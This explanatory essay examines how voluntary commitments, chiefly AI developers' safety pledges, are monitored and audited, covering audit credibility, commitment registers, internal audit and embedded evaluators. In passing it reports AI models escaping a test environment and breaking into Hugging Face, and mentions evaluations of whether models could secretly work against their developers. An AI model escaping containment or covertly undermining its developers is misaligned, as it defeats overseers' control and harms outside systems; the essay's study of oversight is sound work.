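# How organisations track and verify voluntary commitments, and what makes the monitoring credible

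## What a voluntary commitment is and when a report on it can be believed

A voluntary commitment is a stated promise to act in a way that no law required at the time. Manufacturers promise to pollute less than the legal limit, clothing brands promise to inspect the factories that supply them, and governments promise to publish their spending. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised, among other things, to test those models for dangerous abilities and to guard them against theft. Breaking such a promise often carries no penalty, so its value depends largely on whether anyone can tell if the organisation is keeping it.

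Suppose a bakery puts a sign in its window promising to give all its unsold bread to the night shelter down the road every evening. This commitment is voluntary because no law requires it. Compliance means doing what was promised, which here is giving the shelter all the unsold bread every evening. Adequacy means that the promise, if kept, would achieve its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent waste, and the bakery usually has sixty loaves left over but the shelter can use only twenty, the promise is inadequate, because the shelter will usually throw away forty loaves even when the baker complies fully.

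Monitoring means collecting information over time on whether the baker is keeping the promise. It can be as simple as having whoever locks up write the number of loaves in a notebook. Verification means checking the baker's claim against evidence that the baker does not fully control, such as the shelter's own record of deliveries.

People often confuse compliance with adequacy, but a company can easily comply with a policy that demands very little. The confusion matters more with AI than with bread. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its own safety policy, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, would limit the risk enough.

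### The information gap

The person who locks up the bakery knows where the bread went. The owner, who went home at four, has to rely on the notebook, and customers can see only the sign.

Homewood and colleagues describe the same gap at AI companies, between the people who carry out a safety policy and nearly everyone else. The second group includes customers, governments, the public, rival companies and developers who build products on the models. Inside the company, it includes senior managers, the board of directors and staff who work on something else. A board that assures the public in good faith that the company keeps its promises may only be repeating what it heard from the managers whose work is in question. Staff may even tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to their own senior managers.

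Rivals have a particular stake in whether a report can be believed. Homewood and colleagues point out that some AI companies define the risk they will accept partly by what their competitors have already released. A company that wrongly believes a competitor is cutting corners therefore has a reason to do the same.

One case gives an idea of how long the gap can last. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with executives months before the break-in and that the concerns went unheeded. The public learned of these warnings when the newspaper published its report on 29 September, more than two months after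 the break-in.

A company can fail to show that it kept a commitment without acting in bad faith. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that a company may not disclose how it protects its models because the details would help a thief, or because it shared the information with a government and has no authority to release it. They also list less innocent possibilities, in which a company claims to take part but does nothing, does only part of what it promised, or acts in ways that outsiders cannot check. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is withholding details for a good reason or has done nothing.

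### The promises AI developers have made

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to:

1. have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it;
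4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

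The promises in the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, vary widely in how easily an outsider could check them. Companies promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, which an auditor could check using the access logs. They also promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of evidence that would show a breach. The text does not define when a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break it into thirty yes-or-no questions themselves to score the sixteen companies. They also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises.

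The scope of the commitments also changed between July and September. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market. A signatory could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and have no obligations for it under those clauses. For the September signatories, Wang and colleagues report, the White House changed the point of comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Whether a company had complied could therefore depend on which version it had signed, even for the same model.

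At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The policy had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing whether the policy is adequate and whether the company follows it, so a company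 could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders take part.

These published policies, called safety frameworks, set out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The first ones appeared in September 2023, slightly before the Seoul pledge, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR also counts four companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the original sixteen. By May 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR's page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published one when METR compiled it.

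These frameworks are awkward to check because they change and their wording is vague. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so a claim that the company follows its framework means little without a version number. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, the wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments or whether its planned responses would be adequate.

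Frameworks are also ceasing to be purely voluntary. According to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new American rules, California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, a New York law on frontier AI takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A framework from 2023 still counts as a voluntary commitment because no law required it at the time, but a large Californian developer could not now withdraw it and publish nothing.

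The most recent of the pledges is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, runs to a single page plus signatures. Its four points, which Tom's Hardware, in *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reproduces in some detail, come to this:

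1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should also keep the models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team, with the power to do the job, makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
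4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both the internal and the outside checkers, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

(A control, in this vocabulary, is a specific action or safeguard that puts a commitment into practice and that someone can test. A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights would be one.)

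Three of the four points in the Joint Commitment are about who will check, whereas most of the promises from 2023 and 2024 are about what a company will do. Trump called it "morally binding", though no law enforces it. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the White House and Seoul pledges.

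Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the document in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. One large question is how far a clean report from one of these auditors could be trusted.

### How far a favourable report should move a reader

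Suppose a checker examines a company and reports that it is keeping its commitment. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, tells a reader how much to make of that. Write C for "the company complies" and P(C) for how likely the reader thought this beforehand. Then:

P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) ÷ [ P(pass | C) × P(C) + P(pass | not C) × P(not C) ]

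The left side is the reader's belief in compliance after seeing a pass. The right side is the share of all passes, honest or not, that come from companies that really comply.

Suppose that 100 of 200 companies keep their commitments and 100 do not, so a reader who knows nothing else about a company would put the chance that it complies at 50%. A lenient checker passes 95 of the compliant companies, wrongly failing the other five, perhaps over missing paperwork, and also passes 80 of the companies that break their commitments. Of the 175 companies that pass, 95 comply, or about 54%. A favourable report from this checker therefore raises the reader's estimate by only about four percentage points.

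A strict checker might pass the same 95 compliant companies but only 20 of the others. Then 95 of the 115 passes are correct, and the reader's confidence that a company that passed is compliant rises to about 83%.

The lenient and strict checkers treat compliant companies the same and differ only in how they treat companies that are breaking the commitment. It therefore makes sense to call monitoring credible when its favourable reports would be much less likely if the company were in breach. Treating compliant companies better makes a pass only slightly more reliable. If the lenient checker never failed one by mistake, the chance that a company it passed was complying would be 56% rather than 54%. If the strict checker cut undeserved passes from 20 in 100 to 5, the chance would be 95%.

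The starting point matters too:

| Belief in compliance before the report | After a pass from the lenient checker | After a pass from the strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 54% |
| 50% | 54% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |

Someone who already trusts the company will find either report reassuring, but more because of that trust than because of the report. A sceptic who starts at 20% confidence will rise slightly above 50% only if the report comes from the strict checker.

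A fail from the lenient checker, however, is rare and deserves attention. The checker fails only 5 compliant companies and 20 non-compliant ones, so a fail lowers the probability that a company complied from 50% to 20%.

These pass rates are illustrative, and a reader of a real report has to guess the actual ones. Companies seldom keep all their promises or break all of them, so the calculation works best for one promise at a time. A pass, even from a strict checker, is not evidence that the promise was adequate.

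### What makes a checker strict

A reviewer can fail a company only for something the reviewer can see, so a report's credibility depends first on access. Homewood and colleagues divide the information a reviewer might use into structural (such as organisation charts and public documents), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (from sources such as staff interviews) and technical (including the company's code and monitoring systems). A company that has a written programme for catching insider theft but has never run it can have the same organisation chart as a company that runs the programme every day. A reviewer who sees only the chart will pass both, so a pass is no evidence that the programme runs. The most limited review that Homewood and colleagues outline uses only structural information. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because reviewers can leak or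 misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access banking data stored by Capital One.

Access is of little use to a reviewer who cannot interpret the evidence. An accounting firm knows how to test whether people follow a procedure but may not recognise a badly designed test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. For reviews more ambitious than the minimum, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the big accounting firms with a firm that evaluates AI models, or with other specialists. Even a very able reviewer cannot verify a commitment worded so loosely that no finding would count as a breach. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that commitments state in advance what evidence would show completion.

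The Joint Commitment calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define "independent". *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, notes that it also leaves out the auditor's qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods, and any rule on publishing results. The article makes the fair point that an auditor the company picks and pays can still do a meaningful review. The worry is that such an auditor has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour, which could turn the 20 undeserved passes into 80.

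Independence between checkers also matters, because the Joint Commitment relies on several layers of them. Two strict checkers who make their mistakes independently would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 96%. But if the internal team and the outside auditor both work from the same file that management prepared, they will tend to miss the same things, and the second check may add almost nothing.

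Finally, the checker or someone else has to be free to publish bad news. Suppose a company can hire up to three strict checkers in turn, withhold any fails, and publish the first pass it gets. Even if every checker is honest and passes only 20% of non-compliant companies, a non-compliant company with three tries has about a 49% chance of getting a pass. The chance that a company with a published pass is compliant then falls from 83% to 67%.

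Homewood and colleagues set out a range of options for disclosure, from nothing at all to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Near the bottom is a bare acknowledgement that a review took place. A company could issue that sentence after a pass or after a fail, so a reader who started at 50% should stay there. (The decision to invite a reviewer might count for a little, if companies with something to hide are less inclined to do so.)

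## Writing, assigning and checking commitments inside a company

When a chief executive signs a pledge, most of the people who will have to keep it work elsewhere in the company, so someone has to turn it into tasks with named owners and deadlines. How well they do this limits how much any later check can establish.

Companies already record, assign and check their legal duties. The main international standard for this work is ISO 37301, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021. It defines compliance obligations as both what an organisation must do by law and what it has chosen to do, so a voluntary pledge goes on the same list as a tax rule. An organisation that follows the standard identifies its obligations, keeps a written record of them, watches for new and changed ones, works out where it is most likely to break them, and sets up controls. A commitments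 register is the same kind of record for promises, with one line for each commitment listing its owner, deadline, required evidence and status.

Outside bodies certify companies against the standard. A certificate is good evidence that a company has a system for managing its obligations, but much weaker evidence that it met any particular obligation.

### Splitting the promise

The Joint Commitment is useful for practice because it is short and its sentences contain several duties each. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces the sentence about the internal team, which contains at least four. The team must exist. The company must "empower" it, which in practice means giving it access to records, a budget and the right to demand answers. The team must check all the controls, and someone must fix any problems it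 finds.

A company could name a team in December but give it no access, and it would have done only one of those four things. If the register had a single line for the whole sentence, the person filling it in would have to mark it "done" or "not done", and either would mislead the reader.

Splitting can also go too far, since nobody will keep a register of nine hundred lines up to date. A workable rule is to stop when one piece of evidence could show whether the line has been met. An appointment letter is enough to show that the team exists. Showing that it checks every control requires comparing a list of its tests with a complete list of the controls, and a company that has no complete list will discover this when it tries to make the comparison.

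### Scope, trigger, deadline and evidence

The scope of a duty is what it applies to. The signatories promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", so someone has to decide whether a model that only the company's own staff use counts as deployed, and whether a model being tested counts as either in training or deployed. The second question matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment.

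A trigger is the event that starts the duty. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a fairly good one. It required a full new assessment of a model's abilities after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. An engineer can check whether either has happened. With a trigger such as "when risks become significant", the person who owes the duty also decides whether it has begun.

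The Joint Commitment had no deadlines for its first nine weeks. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

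The commitment's wording lets a company whose board committee never meets say that it aimed to hold meetings. Nobody has said what the minimum standards must contain. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then wait years for a result.

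The auditor's job also changed slightly between September and December. Under the pledge, an outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, but in the White House's December statement, the companies hire an auditor to "monitor model safety". A specialist who tests whether a model will help plan a cyberattack is monitoring model safety, but may learn nothing about whether the company's controls would detect the model giving that help in use. A careful register lists the two wordings separately, so that work on one isn't counted towards the other.

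The last step is to state what evidence would be enough, preferably before the deadline, while nobody yet knows which answer will be convenient. If the commitment is to hire an auditor, a press release is weak evidence. A signed contract is much better if it states what the auditor may see, who chooses the staff to interview and when the auditor will report.

### One owner and several contributors

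Each line needs one person who answers for it. That person need not do all the work, and usually can't.

A company might promise that only people whose jobs require it may open the files that hold a model's weights. The security team runs the access system, but research managers say who needs access, the personnel office tells security when someone leaves, and the lawyers write the terms for contractors. If the personnel office reports a resignation a week late, a former employee keeps access for that week and the company breaks its promise, even though the security team did everything right. The commitment's owner is responsible for noticing such delays, so the register should list what each unit owes the owner and by when. If the owner is "the leadership team", each member can assume that another is watching.

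An owner also needs enough authority to make other units act, so ownership tends to go to senior people, who often have a stake in releasing the product on time. For example, under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, ensures that the policy has enough resources, receives reports of possible noncompliance and tells the board about any that could lead to catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post that month from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Everyone at the company knows who the owner is, and a co-founder is hard to ignore. But a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's success, so somebody else has to check the officer's decisions.

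Other developers have described ownership less clearly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework assigns approval of its response plans to corporate bodies "such as" three named councils, joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which council would be accountable for a bad plan. By contrast, xAI's draft framework of the same month said the company intended to appoint a risk owner for each main type of danger.

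OpenAI divides the work among several bodies. Under its 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the decisions, and a Safety and Security Committee of directors oversees the process. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from three dismissed members of its safety staff (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) to the people responsible for safety oversight, is addressed to that committee, the advisory group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. The three may have wanted the widest audience, but a member of staff with an urgent problem would do better with a single named contact.

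The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared the leading developers in July 2026 and found that their frameworks had become fuller but sometimes still lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

### Controls, exceptions and changes

Once a duty has an owner, the company links it to the controls that carry it out. Anthropic, for example, states that it protects its models with two-party controls, individual checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. A reviewer can test the two-party control by reading its design and judging whether it would stop a lone employee from opening the files. The reviewer can also pull fifty access events from the past three months and check whether each one involved two people. A control that looks sound on paper can fail this second test, perhaps because engineers share a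 password when they are in a hurry.

One control often serves several pledges. Anthropic reports that its voluntary pledges overlap considerably in what they require on safety, security and responsible development. This overlap saves work, since one test can supply evidence for several pledges, but one broken control can also put the company in breach of several at once. The register should therefore let a reader look up every pledge that depends on a given control.

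The status column needs to show whether a duty is done, not yet due, missed, or covered by an exception the company has granted. For each exception, the register should show who approved it, why, and when it runs out, because an exception with no end date amounts to an unannounced change of policy. When the wording of a promise changes, the company has to keep the old wording on file with its dates.

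### A register for the Joint Commitment

The companies have not published registers for the Joint Commitment, but its text and the December dates are enough to draft one. The owners below are suggestions.

| Duty | Deadline | Owner | Who must contribute | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Head of safety | Research, security, product teams | A full list of controls, records showing that each one ran, and results of tests on them |
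| Internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 | Head of internal audit | Safety, security, legal | Appointment by the board, a written right of access, and a list of tests done and problems still open |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for results | Chair of the board committee | Legal, safety, security | A signed contract covering scope, access and publication, then the report itself |
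| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Chair of the board | Company secretary, internal team, outside auditor | Names and interests of members, dated minutes, and a deadline for fixing each problem |

The head of safety is responsible for the controls, but someone else hires the auditor, because the auditor will judge the head of safety's work.

The next table shows what the companies had made public by 6 December 2026. "None found" means a search on the company's name turned up nothing. "Not checked" means nobody ran that search, so the entry is not evidence either way. Apart from the auditors, little was due to be public by then, and "none found" does not indicate a breach.

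| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for the pledge | None found | None found | Not checked |
| Controls | Safeguards that predate the pledge; roadmap under the pledge: none found | Monitoring systems, which assessors will examine; roadmap under the pledge: none found | Not checked |
| Internal team | None found | None found | Not checked |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | METR, working inside the company since October; SecureBio and Accenture also named | Agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced 16 November | Not checked |
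| Board committee | None found | Safety and Security Committee predates the pledge; meeting under the pledge: none found | Not checked |

(xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is the name in the White House's December statement.)

Only the entry for the outside auditor contains much detail, and both companies filled it in before there was a deadline. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the Joint Commitment and announces that a team from METR has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. They cannot see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. METR can publish its analyses without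 Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact passages only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

OpenAI's arrangement is more piecemeal, with four outside groups each examining something different, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says this work supports its promise of independent assessment under the Joint Commitment.

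Those four assignments may not cover the whole pledge. The signatories also promised controls on biological and chemical threats, and none of the assignments is clearly about those. If OpenAI kept a register like the one above, it would split the auditor line by type of control and list the biological and chemical parts as unassigned until someone took them on. Anthropic's choice of SecureBio is at least relevant to that gap, although naming an organisation doesn't show which controls it will test.

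Some of this activity was not a result of the signing. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside the company) on 12 September, more than two weeks before the ceremony. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated 18 September, already listed verifying that a developer keeps its safety commitments as one purpose of such evaluators. A register should therefore record where each promise came from and when the work on it began. Otherwise the same work can look like new evidence of good faith each time the company signs another commitment.

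### What companies publish about their own promises

Anthropic tracks its voluntary commitments on a public page in its Transparency Hub. The July 2026 edition sorts the company's activities by theme, such as risk assessment, cybersecurity or child safety. Under each theme, it lists the pledges those activities serve, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Seoul commitments. Earlier editions remain available in half-yearly archives, so readers can see what changed.

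The page also distinguishes Anthropic's legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and other legal requirements, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. This helps readers work out which commitments the company could drop at any time.

As a register, though, the page has large gaps. It doesn't give an owner, deadline or status for each pledge, and some of its statements are much easier to check than others. Anthropic states that it publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and shares them with its board. Readers can check the publication interval from the reports' dates. But Anthropic introduces a list of nine ways of assessing risk, from expert consultation to testing before release, with "we may employ the following techniques", which would be true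 whether or not it used any of them.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closer to a tracked list. The company introduced it with the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap set public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company said it would publicly grade its progress on them. One goal was to build central records of all its essential AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. If completed, those records would be valuable to an auditor.

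Grades suit work that can be partly finished. They also weaken the promise, because Anthropic describes these items as goals rather than hard commitments, so a poor grade is disappointing but doesn't breach a commitment. Anthropic chooses the goals, does the work and grades the results. Such a roadmap gives readers a fair idea of what Anthropic is trying to do, but they need evidence from someone else to know how well it is doing.

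### Who checks the owners

Large organisations usually divide the checking into three layers. The operating units run the controls and are responsible for the results. A compliance function keeps the register, follows up on late evidence and questions weak answers. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines, because they have an interest in a favourable report. ISO 37301 calls for similar protection for the compliance function, including independence and direct access to the governing body.

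Suppose the bakery from earlier had grown into a chain of eighty shops. Each shop manager would be responsible for keeping the promise to give away unsold bread. Someone at head office would collect the delivery figures and call the shops that sent none. An internal auditor would visit a few of the eighty shops unannounced at closing time, compare the figures with the shelters' receipts, and tell the board what head office had missed.

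Internal audit is routine in banks and listed companies, but for safety at AI companies it is still largely a proposal. The fullest version is a design study, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which weighs the options mostly by applying professional auditing standards and existing work on AI governance. The study did not test its designs in a company. It found that outsiders were testing particular models and companies were earning security certificates, but there was little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. The outside evaluators embedded in AI companies in late 2026 have begun to provide some of that assurance.

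In their scheme the head of internal audit, known as the chief audit executive, draws up a plan from the company's biggest risks, and the board approves it. An audit can then look at three levels:

- the model: whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether filters still block harmful answers when someone is trying hard to get round them;
- the systems around it: whether the logs capture what matters, who can reach unreleased models, and whether staff respond when an alarm goes off;
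- the governance: who can stop a release, how a warning reaches the board, and who can overrule whom.

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but Gomez and colleagues rate it as the most expensive of the three kinds of audit, the one that delays releases most, and the one whose findings go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways round the safeguards. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss roughly two releases in three. Even the most thorough audit of a model can't show whether a thief could copy it. Gomez and colleagues rate system audits in the middle on all three counts, and governance audits as the cheapest, least disruptive and longest lasting. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but one audit may catch a weakness that another misses.

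It may be overconfident to expect governance to stay the same in an industry that rewrites its safety frameworks so often. If the rules about who decides what can change several times a year, a governance audit from January may be out of date by June.

A company can use an in-house team, hire an outside firm, or have an internal chief audit executive bring in specialists. An in-house team protects the company's secrets better than an outside firm does, but raises more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option, partly because the chief audit executive can then decide which specialist sees which secrets.

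Choosing how often to audit involves a similar trade-off. Annual audits disrupt staff least, but their findings go out of date soonest. Quarterly audits, quick reviews after particular events and continuous automated checks keep the findings current, but they take up the time of the safety staff whose work the audits are supposed to protect. Gomez and colleagues sensibly recommend different frequencies for different subjects. Reviewing the board's terms of reference every week would achieve little, as would checking a filter once a year when attackers probe it daily.

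Access is the hardest of the choices, because an auditor could leak the same material that makes an audit convincing. To limit this risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest that the company grant access in tiers, let auditors inspect the most sensitive material only in a closed environment, or restrict how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. The company could also use any of these measures to slow an unwelcome inquiry, so someone other than the managers under audit should settle disputes about access.

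That someone is normally the board or one of its committees, which is why the signatories' promise of an independent committee matters. A director can be independent of the managers and still have strong reasons to want the company to grow quickly. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site by critics of the company, notes that nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, also sit on the business's board. The critics argue that these nine have to serve the charitable mission and the investors at once. It is debatable whether that disqualifies any of them from a safety committee, but a register should at least show which directors are on the committee and what other interests they have.

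Anthropic sends its risk reports to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This gives the reports more disinterested readers, but the trustees still depend on what the company writes in them. Internal audit is meant to provide a second source of information.

### An internal check that found lapses

In October 2024, about a year after adopting the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had not always followed the policy to the letter. Staff had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It was unclear how and where they should record changes to the policy's placeholder evaluations, which were meant for use until better ones existed. In some tests, the model might have performed slightly better if the company had used standard techniques, such as letting it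 reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

A good register is meant to catch all three failures: a missed deadline, a change with no proper record, and a problem caused by not deciding beforehand what would count as an adequate test.

Anthropic argued that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, because it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and its models were still well short of the dangerous thresholds. That is persuasive about the delay and the paperwork. The weak testing is more serious, because a test that fails to bring out what a model can do makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic's answer relied on its models being far below the thresholds. The same lapse in testing would have mattered much more by 2025, when, as Gomez and colleagues note, new models were crossing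 thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and triggering stronger protections.

The disclosure makes Anthropic's monitoring somewhat more believable, since a checker who sometimes reports failures is more credible than one who never does. But Anthropic carried out the review, judged how much the lapses mattered and decided what to publish. A company that wanted to look candid while risking little would choose to disclose lapses much like these, so the disclosure should only slightly reduce a sceptic's doubts.

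Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and a more flexible policy. Better tracking makes breaches easier to find, but a more flexible policy can reduce their number without any change in behaviour, because it may allow conduct that the old policy prohibited. In the same revision, Anthropic allowed six months, instead of three, between assessments of models it was still fine-tuning. It may well have been right that rushed tests are poor tests, but a later record of meeting every deadline would be weaker evidence of improved compliance than it seemed, because the deadlines had become easier to meet.

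### Where the process fails

Some promises never reach the register. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. When the company announced its four assessors in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms looked much more restrictive. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it plausible that OpenAI was meeting the Joint Commitment, but pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone there was responsible for keeping that pledge. An executive's public promise needs a register entry and an owner by the next morning, or the company will tend to measure itself against whichever promise is easier to keep.

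A vague trigger can do as much harm as a missing owner. The signatories promised that their board committees would see to it that the company fixes any issues "identified". Suppose an engineer tells a manager that a test environment looks leaky, and the manager thinks it is probably fine. Has anyone identified an issue? If a concern, like those OpenAI staff reportedly raised before the break-in, becomes an issue only when a senior person agrees that it is one, the duty to fix it starts when that person chooses. It would be safer to start the clock when a member of staff files the concern, and to make someone write down the reason for closing it. (Whether staff dare to file it is a separate problem.)

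Evidence loses much of its value when the people being examined produce or choose it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which of its staff they talk to. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which protects readers by showing them that there is a gap and roughly where it is. The same problem arises inside a company when the owner of a control fills in a box saying that the control works and the compliance team simply files the answer. The team can avoid this by drawing its sample straight from the access logs, provided the owner cannot edit them.

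Finally, auditors can end up working for the people they audit. The signatories promised that their internal teams would report to a board committee, but not that the teams would be independent of the managers they check. A company could meet the December deadline by naming a group under the head of safety as its internal team, and the head of safety would then set the pay of the people testing the head of safety's controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors' professional standards address this by giving the board a say in appointing and removing the chief audit executive. When the companies announce their teams, the most useful detail will be who can dismiss each team's leader.

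## Tracking commitments across many organisations

A company's own register only has to make sense to that company. Suppose every bakery in a city copied the sign about unsold bread. One would count loaves, another would weigh them, a third would report "most evenings", and a dozen would report nothing. To find out how well the city's bakeries were keeping the promise, someone would have to keep a list of those that had made it, send them all the same form, ring the ones that didn't return it, and decide whether "most evenings" was enough.

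A secretariat is an office that does this work for a group of organisations. Many secretariats do the first three jobs but skip the fourth, which makes enemies and is the hardest.

### The Open Government Partnership

The Open Government Partnership is a voluntary association of governments that promise to be more transparent and to involve the public more. Membership creates no legal obligations. Eight governments, including the United States, founded it with civil society leaders in 2011. By January 2026 it had over 70 countries and 150 local governments.

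Members typically write an action plan of numbered commitments every two years, and they are supposed to draft it jointly with civil society groups. For each commitment, the government should name a lead agency, set milestones and publish progress updates.

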